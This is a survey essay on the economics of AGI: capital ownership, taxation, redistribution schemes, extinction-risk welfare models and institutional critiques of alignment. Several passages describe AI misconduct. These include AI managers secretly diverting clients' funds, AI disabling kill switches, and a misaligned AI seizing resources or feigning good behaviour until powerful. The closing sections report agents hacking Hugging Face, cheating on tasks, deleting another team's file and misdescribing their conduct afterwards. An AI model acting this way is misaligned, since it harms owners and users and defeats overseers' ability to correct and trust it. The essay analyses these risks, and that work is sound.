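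Who ends up owning the capital would also depend on how people invest. Suppose a risky investment either triples the money or loses all of it each year, with equal odds. The average return is 50 percent, but someone who bets everything each year has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of having any money left after ten years. Under the Kelly rule, a formula for maximising long-run growth, an investor bets a quarter of her fortune each year and typically gains about 6 percent a year. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same investment opportunities, people who invest roughly this way almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

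The outlook for poor countries is similar. Over about the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and methods made their underused workers much more productive. If production no longer needs workers, Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop, so that countries' relative incomes per person stay roughly in proportion to the capital they start with. Oil or minerals would help some countries, but natural resources account for only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of those in poor countries.

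In the interview with Patel, Trammell advised these countries to buy broad holdings in the global economy now, while also training people in case AGI is slow to arrive. Imas said that whether broad holdings would be enough depends on whether AI resembles electricity, whose benefits went mostly to its users, or social media, whose profits went mostly to the platforms. If a handful of AI companies captured the gains, a country holding an ordinary stock index might miss much of the growth.

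### Whether the machines serve their owners

This argument assumes that AI serves its owners and that somebody enforces ownership. The income from robots has to go to their owners, AI entrepreneurs have to build companies for their owners, and AI advisers have to invest for their clients. Trusts designed to last for centuries need courts that uphold them and trustees that follow their terms.

None of the 30 footnotes in Trammell and Patel's essay mentions misalignment. The closest describes an economy in which the state owns all the capital while AI entrepreneurs compete and try out new products. Trammell and Patel use this example to explain that state ownership need not mean central planning, and they assume the AI entrepreneurs would not keep the proceeds. The main text warns that a ruling elite could suppress revolts with a robotic army, but this danger also assumes that the AI obeys.

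Even slight disobedience by AI systems could change who ends up with the wealth. The owner described earlier saves 90 percent of her 20 percent return. If the AI systems managing her fortune divert 1 percent of it each year into a fund they control, her fortune still grows by 17 percent a year, so she may not notice a problem. The fund also earns 20 percent, and the systems never spend any of it, so after 50 years it holds 46 percent of the combined total. The systems are more patient investors than she is, so by Trammell and Patel's reasoning their fund will eventually own nearly everything.

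In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz first grants the unstated premises about human ownership and control in the essay he is responding to. He agrees that if governments also redistribute little, inequality grows without bound, which he calls "basic math". He then disputes the premises, arguing that AI systems instructed to maximise returns would be the best investors. If the law lets them own property, they will therefore end up with the capital, even if everyone respects human property. If it doesn't, he argues, they will find it hard to do business.

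Mowshowitz also writes that he sees no path to the world the essay describes, even with "all senses of AI alignment" solved. His doubts about property and political control would therefore remain even if AI were perfectly obedient. Kulveit raised a related objection in a comment under the essay, predicting that the human share of capital would fall to roughly zero.

### Taxing capital, and who pays

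Trammell and Patel recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital, ideally worldwide. They argue that redistribution would be easier to justify after full automation because it would no longer weaken anyone's incentive to work hard or start a company. But redistribution would slow growth, because growth would depend on how much owners save.

Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying a capital tax as long as their labour still mattered. If savers insist on a return of 4 percent after tax and the government takes half of all income from capital, machines have to earn 8 percent before tax. Savers let the stock of machines shrink until machines earn that much. Workers then have fewer machines, and their wages fall. An international agreement would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still spend it instead of reinvesting it.

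In this model, a tax on capital would make workers worse off in the long run even if the government gave them all the revenue. The tax would shrink the stock of capital, so it would raise less than workers lost in wages. In the first years, owners would bear most of the cost because their machines already exist. Albrecht assumes that savers supply any amount of capital at a fixed return, and workers would lose less if that assumption is wrong.

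Albrecht is less convincing about an economy that barely needs workers. The return on a machine would then depend almost entirely on technology, and there would be little wage income left to reduce. Owners would have to accept a lower return, and the main harm would be slower growth.

How much a tax on capital income slows growth depends heavily on the tax rate. Suppose capital earns 20 percent a year, owners save 90 percent of what they keep, and the people who receive the tax revenue spend all of it. Without a tax, the economy grows by 18 percent a year and is about 3,900 times as large after 50 years. If the government takes half of all capital income, growth falls to 9 percent and the economy becomes only 74 times as large. With a 1 percent tax, it becomes about 3,600 times as large, and the tax by then pays out 36 times the economy's original annual income each year. No real economy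 is likely to grow like this for 50 years, but the example shows that preventing poverty could take a far smaller tax than preventing inequality.

Mowshowitz would settle for preventing poverty. He would gladly accept being 1,000 times richer and not ageing while other people owned galaxies, as long as politics stayed stable. His main worry about great wealth is that it turns into political power. Trammell and Patel share that worry, and it is a large part of their case for redistributing capital as well as the income from it.

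Collecting the tax would be difficult because owners could put new investment elsewhere. If an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its tax, she could reinvest all her returns in the other. At a 5 percent return, she would have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the other after about eight years. At 20 percent, this would take just over two years, and at 100 percent, about seven months. Trammell and Patel add that robot factories would not need to be near skilled workers, and that some could operate in international waters or in space.

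Governments can put pressure on today's tax havens because most have small economies. In 2010, for example, the United States made Switzerland give up bank secrecy by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments to foreign banks. But in an automated world, a haven that attracted most new investment might soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will help governments monitor one another and make binding commitments. That would require AI that several rival governments could trust, which is a stronger requirement than AI that obeys one of them.

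Mowshowitz thinks a global tax would be quite feasible if the main powers wanted it, because governments can control the movement of capital and pressure weaker countries. He doubts voters would still be among those powers once they no longer supplied economic or military strength.

Every alternative tax has its own weakness:

- Trammell and Patel favour taxing large inheritances because people care less about what they leave behind than about what they can spend themselves, so the tax would discourage less saving. Mowshowitz replies that very rich people may stop dying.
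- Taxing land and minerals would neither slow growth nor drive anything abroad, but it could raise only about 5 percent of income for as long as natural resources earned no more than that.
- A flat tax on consumption, paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving. It would not stop wealth from concentrating either, and it would raise little from AI systems that reinvested everything.
- A rule that owners must spend a minimum share of their wealth would limit the heaviest savers. Mowshowitz objects that it would cause enormous waste.

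Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend taxing rents, which are profits above the normal return that investors require. Such a tax would address much of Albrecht's objection, because savers would still receive the return they require. The tax authority would have to distinguish rents from normal returns, which would be hard for companies whose main asset is secret technology.

### Cash, services or shares

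Governments also have to decide what to do with the money. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) distinguishes the proposals mainly by how much control they give people over capital. The final column below adds what each scheme would need to last.

| Scheme | What people receive | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of robots | The owners' willingness to give and to press one another to do so |
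| Universal basic income | Regular cash | A state that can tax AI companies and chooses to go on paying |
| Universal basic services | Free food, housing, health care and so on | The same, and a state that provides the services well |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares that the state owns | A state that runs the fund for its citizens, and companies that obey shareholders |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Courts that protect small shareholders, and companies that obey them |
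| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares, and devices that can shut down equipment | Devices that neither the state, rich owners nor AI can disable |

A basic income is the simplest of the public schemes, but a government could stop the payments once people had lost the power to withhold their labour. Shareholders would have a legal claim that did not depend on the next budget, and their dividends would continue even if the company moved abroad. They would still need a state to enforce that claim and AI managers that paid out the profits.

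A kill switch would let people turn off machines, much as workers can now strike. Trammell and Ho say that the idea may sound cartoonish and that a badly designed switch would carry immense risks. A kill switch relies less on courts than the other schemes, but more on technical alignment, since a capable AI system with a goal of staying on might disable it.

Trammell and Ho see some hope in dependence on the state. Rich countries already transfer large sums to old, disabled and destitute people, whose labour earns little. But the governments that make these transfers also answer to working taxpayers, many of whom expect to grow old themselves. Whether democracy would survive without working taxpayers is a separate dispute.

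People could also use a basic income to buy shares for themselves. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might invest for them instead: some people would save too little or invest badly, widespread ownership protects everyone from a few powerful owners, and one large fund may invest more cheaply than millions of small savers.

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven policies by how they would affect welfare and resilience, whether they would strengthen people's agency and democracy, how practical they are, and how well they would hold up across different scenarios. Jacobs and Imas both work at Google DeepMind, and the essay appeared on the website of the DeepMind Institute, whose articles do not represent Google's official view. Assessing democratic empowerment separately from welfare is useful because a generous payment can still leave people powerless.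 But the policies require a government capable of carrying them out, so the review offers little guidance for a world where AI companies or the AI itself could ignore that government.

A Google DeepMind research paper also called *Economic Policy for AGI* assesses 24 labour, welfare and tax measures in an automated multi-agent evaluation. It recommends introducing policies in phases, with a negative income tax at the centre. Under such a tax, the state tops up low incomes and reduces the payment as earnings rise. If the state paid $20,000 to someone with no earnings and reduced the payment by 50 cents per dollar earned, someone earning $20,000 would receive $10,000 and someone earning $40,000 would receive nothing. If wages disappeared, everyone without capital would receive the full $20,000, and the scheme would in effect become a basic income for them.

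In the interview with Patel, Imas explained the trade-off between a negative income tax and universal basic capital. The tax provides insurance from the day it becomes law, but a later government could abolish it when people were no longer able to work. Universal basic capital gives people property of their own, but it takes years to produce much income, and somebody has to choose which companies to include. If the state handed out shares in today's leading AI laboratory and an unknown robotics company later took over the market, people could be left with very little.

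AI companies have begun to discuss such measures too. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists basic income, sovereign wealth funds and equity sharing as possible responses to unprecedented unemployment. The company says it is willing to help pay for the policies it recommends, and has committed $200 million to research on promising ones. Voluntary contributions are closer to the philanthropy in the first row of the table than to a tax, because the company can stop making them.

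Public support is another constraint while elections still decide policy. The policy group CSAIP tested 79 proposals, from wage insurance to a national wealth fund, on 56,000 Americans. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) warns that some policies large enough for the problem face "an uphill battle" for public support. Sharing the gains with other countries would probably be harder still. An American basic income would not help a Nigerian whose country had stopped catching up economically, and Trammell and Patel call hoping for redistribution between countries even more utopian than hoping for a global capital tax.

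## Models that put misalignment back in

Taxes, dividends and shares can spread the output of AI only if the AI leaves that output to people. A smaller group of economists has written models in which the AI may not do so. They ask how much risk faster growth would justify, whether bond markets could provide warning of a disaster, and whether an AI with its own goals would have any reason to spare people.

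### Growth against the risk of extinction

Charles Jones, the economist behind the weak-link model, worked on this trade-off before he joined Anthropic. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a society that decides how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ (delta) of killing everyone. After T years, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Expected welfare is proportional to

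e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where u(c) is the utility, or satisfaction, that a person gets from consuming c for a year. Death counts as zero. Running the AI a little longer is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g, with v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more consumption, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the gain in living standards. Jones values a year of American life at about $250,000 and puts consumption per person at about $40,000, so v(c) is about 6. Growth of 10 percent a year then justifies an extinction risk of at most 1.7 percent a year.

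That limit tightens as people get richer, because extra consumption adds less to utility. Suppose today's consumption is 1 and risk aversion, which Jones calls γ (gamma), is 2. His utility function is then u = 7 − 1/c. Utility is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles, 6.9 if it rises tenfold and 7 if it becomes infinite. People can therefore gain at most 1 from growth, but they lose at least 6 if they die. With a risk aversion of 1, known as log utility, u = 6 + log c. Each doubling of consumption then adds about 0.7, so utility has no maximum.

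With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, society should stop when v reaches 10. Under log utility, that takes a 55-fold rise in consumption, so society runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, v reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57 percent, so society stops after 4.5 years, with a 4 percent total risk of extinction. With a risk aversion of 3, it stops after 2.4 years, with a 2 percent total risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should not start, even under log utility. Jones says he made up both risk figures, and nobody can rule out either one.

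People with different incomes should also disagree about how much risk to accept. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average would accept a yearly risk of up to 4 percent for 10 percent growth, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept only 0.8 percent.

Jones also considers a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or permanently raises growth from 2 to 10 percent. He then increases the benefit to infinite consumption, a life expectancy of 200 years instead of 100, or both. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that would be worth taking.

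| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only slightly more risk than 10 percent growth does, because utility has an upper limit and people are already close to it. For such a society, the decision depends far more on the probability of disaster than on the long-disputed question of whether AI will bring 10 percent growth or explosive growth.

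Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because their value is not subject to the ceiling on the value of consumption. A person who risks dying in order to live longer is risking years of life to gain more years of life. The effect is stronger if society cares more about the distant future. In one such calculation, with infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk is 3 percent without longer lives and 91 percent with them.

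The 91 percent figure is suspect. It comes from adding up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, with almost no discount for the future, so halving the death rate makes the total enormous. Jones's model also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. He acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower all the acceptable risks. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. If a ten-year delay removed most of the danger, society could get most of the benefit of longer lives with much less risk.

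Jones's planner can accept some chance of total loss, whereas the planner in RAND's required-boost calculation would refuse any such chance at a risk aversion of 1 or more. Jones treats death as a finite loss, based on what people pay to avoid small risks to their lives.

### Four ways to avoid or reach disaster

Jones treats the danger as one number. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break it into four. They write p₁ for the probability that AI arrives that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and p₂ for the probability that it then takes over the important decisions. The probability that its goals are misaligned from the start is p₃. Even if they are not, the AI may be impossible to correct later, with probability p₄. The probability of doom, which can mean extinction or permanent disempowerment, is

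p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If a takeover is certain and p₃ and p₄ are both 30 percent, the probability of doom is 51 percent. Someone who considered only the AI's initial goals would put it at 30 percent.

The last term covers AI whose goals are well-intentioned but fixed. For example, rapid growth might release a pollutant whose danger becomes clear only decades later, and the AI would resist changing course. Growiec and Prettner also describe AI that ignores people and AI that maximises a flawed measure of consumption. The measure might omit something vital, such as fresh water, or include something lethal, which the AI would then supply. The AI might also stop working after people have forgotten how to run the economy without it.

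In Growiec and Prettner's model, explosive growth happens only if AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. The AI then no longer takes instructions, so it has to care about human flourishing itself, which is a much stronger requirement than technical alignment. Most forecasts that assume alignment combine very fast growth with AI that still obeys its owners, which Growiec and Prettner consider impossible. They overstate the point, because in Jones's weak-link model an economy that leaves a tenth of its tasks to people can still grow at close to explosive rates for twenty years.

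To compare welfare, Growiec and Prettner assume growth of 1.75 percent a year without a takeover and, in their main case, 30 percent with one. Under log utility and a 3 percent discount rate, society should accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45 percent. If AI brings growth of only 5 percent, the limit falls to 9 percent. With a risk aversion of 2, which they consider realistic, the limit is about one in 100,000 in the main case.

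Jones's limit for the same risk aversion is 4.9 percent, thousands of times higher. The gap comes almost entirely from how the two models value life. Growiec and Prettner express consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. That number looks more like an annual income in dollars. At that level, people already have 99.998 percent of the utility that infinite wealth could give them, and a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Changing only the value of life in their model to match Jones's raises the acceptable risk to about 8 percent. One in 100,000 is therefore not good evidence of how cautious people should be.

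Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, under log utility, society should give up 87.5 percent of its consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would make up this eightfold cut in seven or eight years, so the sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds. The figure is a poor guide to what people should sacrifice now, before any such growth. But a much smaller figure would still justify spending more on safety. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI.

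### What interest rates can reveal

If investors expected either abundance or extinction, their expectations should affect what they pay for bonds. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, work out how, starting from a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here g is the expected growth of consumption, σ (sigma) measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years, and ρ (rho) measures how much less they care about next year than about this one. If ρ is 1 percent and σ is 1, growth of 1 percent a year gives a real interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

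People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save and want to borrow against their future income, which pushes up interest rates. People who expect to die soon also have little reason to save, so a risk of extinction raises the time discount rate ρ and pushes up interest rates too.

A high real interest rate therefore cannot show whether investors expect rapid growth or fear extinction. A rate of 6 percent could mean that they expect 5 percent growth and no extinction risk, or 1 percent growth and a yearly extinction risk of about 4 percent. Share prices cannot show this either. Extinction would make shares worthless, but rapid growth could also lower their price, because high interest rates make future profits worth less today.

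Chow and colleagues find that higher expected growth goes with higher real interest rates, using data on inflation-linked bonds and forecasts for 89 countries. In the forum post that preceded the paper, they noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low and concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it.

Chow and colleagues acknowledge that expected abundance would not raise interest rates if AI brought a stream of new products that people wanted as much as today's. Extra income would then stay valuable, so people would keep saving. Expected extinction would still raise rates. Uncertainty can also push rates down, because people save more when they might not benefit from growth.

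Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has found that transformative AI could raise or lower interest rates. In a model by Maresca (2025), households compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, and interest rates rise well before any breakthrough. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a later model of his in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, the safe interest rate falls to near zero, and the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. Low bond yields are weak evidence against rapid growth if the later model is right. In the standard model, high yields are not evidence that investors expect alignment to succeed.

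### Whether a misaligned AI would spare people

Chow and colleagues define unaligned AI as technology that kills everyone. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) argues that economists should not assume this outcome. He imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and needs zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, so the AI can either buy it or steal it. If governments can punish theft at a reasonable cost, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then considers three harder cases without this protection.

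**Rival AIs.** Several equally strong AIs each control a territory, and people can move between them. An AI that steals everything gets a large haul S this year, but only a small amount s in each later year because people leave with their productive capacity. If it takes a moderate amount T, they stay. The AI does better by holding back if

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

where δ now stands for the weight the AI gives to next year compared with this year. If S is 100, T is 50 and s is 20, the AI leaves people half their zinc as long as it values next year's zinc at 62.5 percent or more of this year's. The argument needs rivals that do not collude and that treat newcomers better than the thief did.

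**A lasting monopolist.** People can't leave if one AI dominates, but the same condition applies. People who lose everything produce little, so theft again reduces what the AI can take later. Thompson borrows this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat has a stake in his subjects' output. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He also warns that designing AI to care only about the short term, which some safety researchers suggest as a way to limit power-seeking, could make a powerful AI more predatory.

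Survival under such a ruler could still be terrible. Thompson accepts that the argument also applies to slavery, where the ruler would give slaves food and healthcare as long as these raised their output.

**Trade on credit.** In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything and no stake in people's future. People respond by producing just enough for themselves, which leaves almost nothing to steal. The AI can get more zinc only by paying for it in advance, which it does if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. For example, if the zinc is worth 80 on delivery and the AI could get 60 by looking elsewhere, it must value later delivery at least 75 percent as much as immediate delivery.

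Thompson describes this as the bleakest case, but people do better in it than under the monopolist because they receive full payment. This result depends on the game ending at delivery, since an AI that could take all the zinc could presumably also take back what it paid.

All three cases assume that human output remains worth taking. Thompson defends this assumption in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage, but comparative advantage implies only that human work keeps some value. People also use land, energy and materials, and a self-interested AI would compare what it gets from people with what it could get by using those resources itself.

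Suppose the AI monopolist takes 50 units of zinc a year from people, and robots could supply 90 a year from the same mine after an initial cost of 300. Replacing the people would gain the AI 40 units a year from the following year, which is worthwhile if it values next year at 88 percent or more of this year. In this example, an AI that values next year at less than 62.5 percent of this year steals everything, one between 62.5 and 88 percent keeps people working, and a more patient one replaces them. If the robots were more expensive, a more patient AI would also keep people working.

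Growiec and Prettner expect that stage to end. They think people will have jobs only while they can compete with machines on price, and that they are "destined to lose eventually". Thompson discusses self-sufficient AI only in the conclusion, where he suggests that people could pay it to limit harms such as pollution. It is hard to see what people could offer an AI that needs nothing from them, or who would enforce the agreement.

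Thompson's argument is much stronger for a period when AI can overpower people but still needs them to run mines, power stations and chip factories. That possibility affects the welfare calculations. Suppose half of all misaligned AIs kill everyone and the other half leave people as well off as they would have been without AI. With a risk aversion of 2, the acceptable probability of misalignment in Jones's single gamble then rises from about 5 percent to about 9 percent.

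### Slow adoption while the danger is unknown

Jones's gamble is all or nothing, but a society can introduce a technology gradually and watch for harm. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a society that chooses when each sector switches to a technology that grows faster but may prove harmful. If a disaster occurs, some sectors cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman consider harms such as disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks rather than extinction.

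In their example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. The chance they give it falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and about 3 percent after 40. If the disaster struck, half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to abandon it, and the damage in each sector would be between one and five times its output.

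If the old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, the best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent, it takes almost 60. Faster growth justifies slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's benefits, the result reverses, and faster growth justifies faster adoption.

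Without government intervention, firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A separate tax for each sector would fix both problems. If that is impractical, a government could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a good safety record.

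Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that taxes alone are not enough when developers disagree about the risks and regulators cannot observe developers' beliefs. They recommend that regulators decide whether each system needs a restricted trial, then use the results of any trial to approve or withdraw the system.

Both approaches rely on problems becoming visible early enough to respond. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however widely it uses the technology. But a misaligned AI might behave well until it controlled enough to act on its own goals, in which case years without problems would be falsely reassuring. Acemoglu and Lensman's model also cannot represent explosive growth, because it requires growth to stay below the 4 percent discount rate. It supports caution about a technology that nearly doubles the growth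 rate, but does not provide a timetable for superintelligence.

### What happens to the aligned forecasts

The forecasts of fast growth can still hold for measured output if AI is misaligned. In Growiec and Prettner's model, machines accumulate by the same equation whether the AI serves people or pursues only paperclips, so measured output could grow enormously after everyone is dead. The forecast of a falling labour share also holds, because it does not depend on the AI's goals.

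Fear of misalignment could slow growth before any takeover, even if the AI turned out to be safe. Erdil and Besiroglu's route to 30 percent growth requires the economy to invest at least a fifth of its output, but savers who feared extinction would spend more and invest less.

Sytsma values each month by which AI agents arrive earlier at about 5 percent of a year's GDP, assuming that they are aligned. But Acemoglu and Lensman show that when a technology might do lasting damage, its greater power can be a reason to wait.

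Owning capital in a fully automated economy can also become a disadvantage. In Thompson's model, a misaligned AI takes a stockpile of zinc first, and people's only protection is the output they have not yet produced. Full automation would remove that protection, so people who then faced a misaligned AI could rely on neither their savings nor their work.

These models all treat alignment failure as something the AI does, either at once or after a delay. They leave out most of the slower process of gradual disempowerment.

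## Whether alignment can be solved separately from institutions

Economic models that allow for misalignment usually treat it as a fact about the technology, separate from institutions. An economist picks a probability that alignment fails, and setting it to zero gives the same forecast as assuming alignment is solved. Critics from economics, philosophy and computer science object that companies, markets and laws help determine both this probability and whose wishes an obedient AI would serve. If they are right, a forecaster can't assume that alignment succeeds and leave the rest of the economy unchanged.

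### An economy that sets the aims

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make the broadest version of this criticism in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They write from the standpoint of post-growth economics, which rejects GDP growth as a goal for rich countries. They argue that an economy that does not serve human wellbeing and the environment is unlikely to produce AI that does.

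Their case against growth as a goal draws on earlier research claiming that producing more still takes more energy and materials, that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people's needs are met, and that growth in rich countries has been slowing anyway. Explosive growth would undermine the last claim but make the first more important. At 30 percent a year, output grows nearly fourteenfold in a decade, so resource use per unit of output would have to fall by 93 percent to keep total use constant.

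O'Neill and colleagues describe five facets of the problem:

- AI's abilities are growing exponentially. The difficulty of the tasks that models can complete has doubled about every seven months, and people tend to underestimate such trends.
- Few constraints apply to its development. AI could transform every industry and may learn to improve itself, while an influential movement in Silicon Valley trusts markets to guide it.
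- Faster growth could overwhelm the environment, because more efficient production tends to lead people to produce and consume more.
- AI could put people out of work, enrich its owners and widen the gap between rich and poor countries.
- It could take over work that gives people purpose. Across 417 occupations, the jobs most exposed to automation on 2013 estimates were less satisfying than average. On 2023 estimates, that link weakens or even reverses.

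Most of these problems could arise even with perfectly obedient AI. O'Neill and colleagues link them to technical alignment only by asserting, without evidence, that developing AGI in a growth-based economy would mean "training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal", and that a superintelligence might then treat people as resources. But an economy can grow even if hardly anyone in it is trying to raise GDP, and developers train models on human ratings, written principles and automatically graded tasks, not on GDP.

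It is easier to defend the weaker claim that companies tend to train AI for what they can measure and sell. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, gives the example of software that tells police where to patrol. The software is meant to reduce crime, but nobody can observe future crime, so developers use past arrests instead. Arrests partly reflect where officers were already patrolling. The software sends more officers to the same areas, they make more arrests there, and the new data seem to confirm the prediction. Commercial pressure may also affect safety research. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes a complaint that alignment work often becomes "product development in disguise".

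LaCroix also argues that nobody can say whether an AI system is aligned without saying for whom, a point close to Korinek and Balwit's distinction between direct and social alignment. LaCroix therefore calls talk of "solving" alignment a category mistake. That claim is too strong for technical alignment, which covers only what designers or users intend. But the argument is a valid objection to models that give all output to one representative consumer, because these models leave out conflict over whose wishes matter.

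LaCroix hypothesizes that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because it had a narrow, measurable task and few people had a direct stake in it. On this hypothesis, a superintelligence at work throughout the economy would be much harder to align, because its tasks would be broad and hard to measure and many people would have a direct stake in them.

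### Competition to release first

O'Neill and colleagues write that companies such as Google and OpenAI are in an arms race, and that competition, profit and speed work against safety. They don't show how this happens or give an example.

This could happen even if both companies would prefer to be careful. Suppose they compete for a market worth 100, and each must decide whether to spend six months testing its new model. If they make the same choice, each gets 50. If only one tests, it gets 20 and its rival gets 80. Skipping the tests raises a company's chance of a serious accident from 1 to 11 percent, and an accident costs the company 100. The table shows its expected profit.

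| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 49 | 19 |
| Company skips the tests | 69 | 39 |

Skipping the tests earns a company 20 more whatever its rival does, so both skip them, and each expects to earn 39 instead of the 49 it would expect if both tested. If the law made a company pay 400 for an accident, testing would earn it 10 more whatever its rival did, and both would test. The engineers know the same amount in both cases, so the difference in safety comes entirely from the law.

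Developing AI faster could be very profitable. Sytsma estimates that the United States would gain $1.4 trillion if takeoff came one month earlier. A company that captured 1% of that would gain $14 billion.

O'Neill and colleagues propose turning the leading laboratories into non-profits with collective ownership, or creating an international institute modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Removing the profit motive would not stop governments or ambitious non-profits from racing each other. O'Neill and colleagues also propose capping the energy or computing power that AI may use. This would slow every laboratory, whoever owned it, but only if governments could enforce the cap.

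O'Neill and colleagues also want AI to "satisfice", which means meeting several minimum standards at once instead of maximising one quantity. The standards would come from the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a diagram of the space in which everyone has enough and resource use stays within the planet's limits. They find it harder to imagine a catastrophe from an AI with this goal than from one told to maximise GDP. Moderate goals may well be safer, but engineers would still have to make the AI follow them. O'Neill and colleagues also suggest that AGI could help societies allocate goods by need instead of price, which again depends on technical alignment.

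### Obedient systems in conflict

Even if every AI system obeyed its operator, the operators would still want incompatible things. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that aligning individual systems does not align groups of them. Suppose a planning office usually receives a few dozen objections a month. AI makes objections almost effortless to write, and 10,000 arrive. The office can no longer function, even though each AI agent that sent one did what its client asked.

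Großmann also cites an experiment with models trained to follow the ethical principles that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Organisations of several agents met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics. Großmann concedes that such studies do not show that each agent was fully aligned to begin with.

Disobedience may also be worse when AI agents act in groups. Großmann describes a recent incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its reasoning, one agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task's intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it."

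The argument about conflict holds without these cases, because two agents ordered to win the same contract can't both succeed, and courts and regulators decide what each may do to win. Giving everyone access to the same AI would not remove the imbalance of power. The forum post *Alignment is not all you need* points out that whoever had the most computing power would then dominate.

Großmann's claim that alignment is unsolvable is weaker. It relies partly on proofs that no general procedure can check every possible AI system against a safety requirement. These proofs concern the worst case, so a particular system could still be safe, and Großmann accepts that engineers can solve narrow alignment problems. An economic forecast only has to assume that failures are rare and limited.

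Großmann makes a stronger point about scale. If a billion agents each did ten tasks a day and one task in a million went seriously wrong, there would be 10,000 serious failures every day. Some of RAND's simulations end with a billion agents.

### How often today's models cheat

The alignment assumption is not yet met even on ordinary office and programming tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat when working as agents. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the worst result, 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was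 still using.

In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. All five tried to cheat, in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). AISI regards its figures as minimums because the automated monitor may have missed some cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when testers asked afterwards, the models described their conduct as wrong less than half the time.

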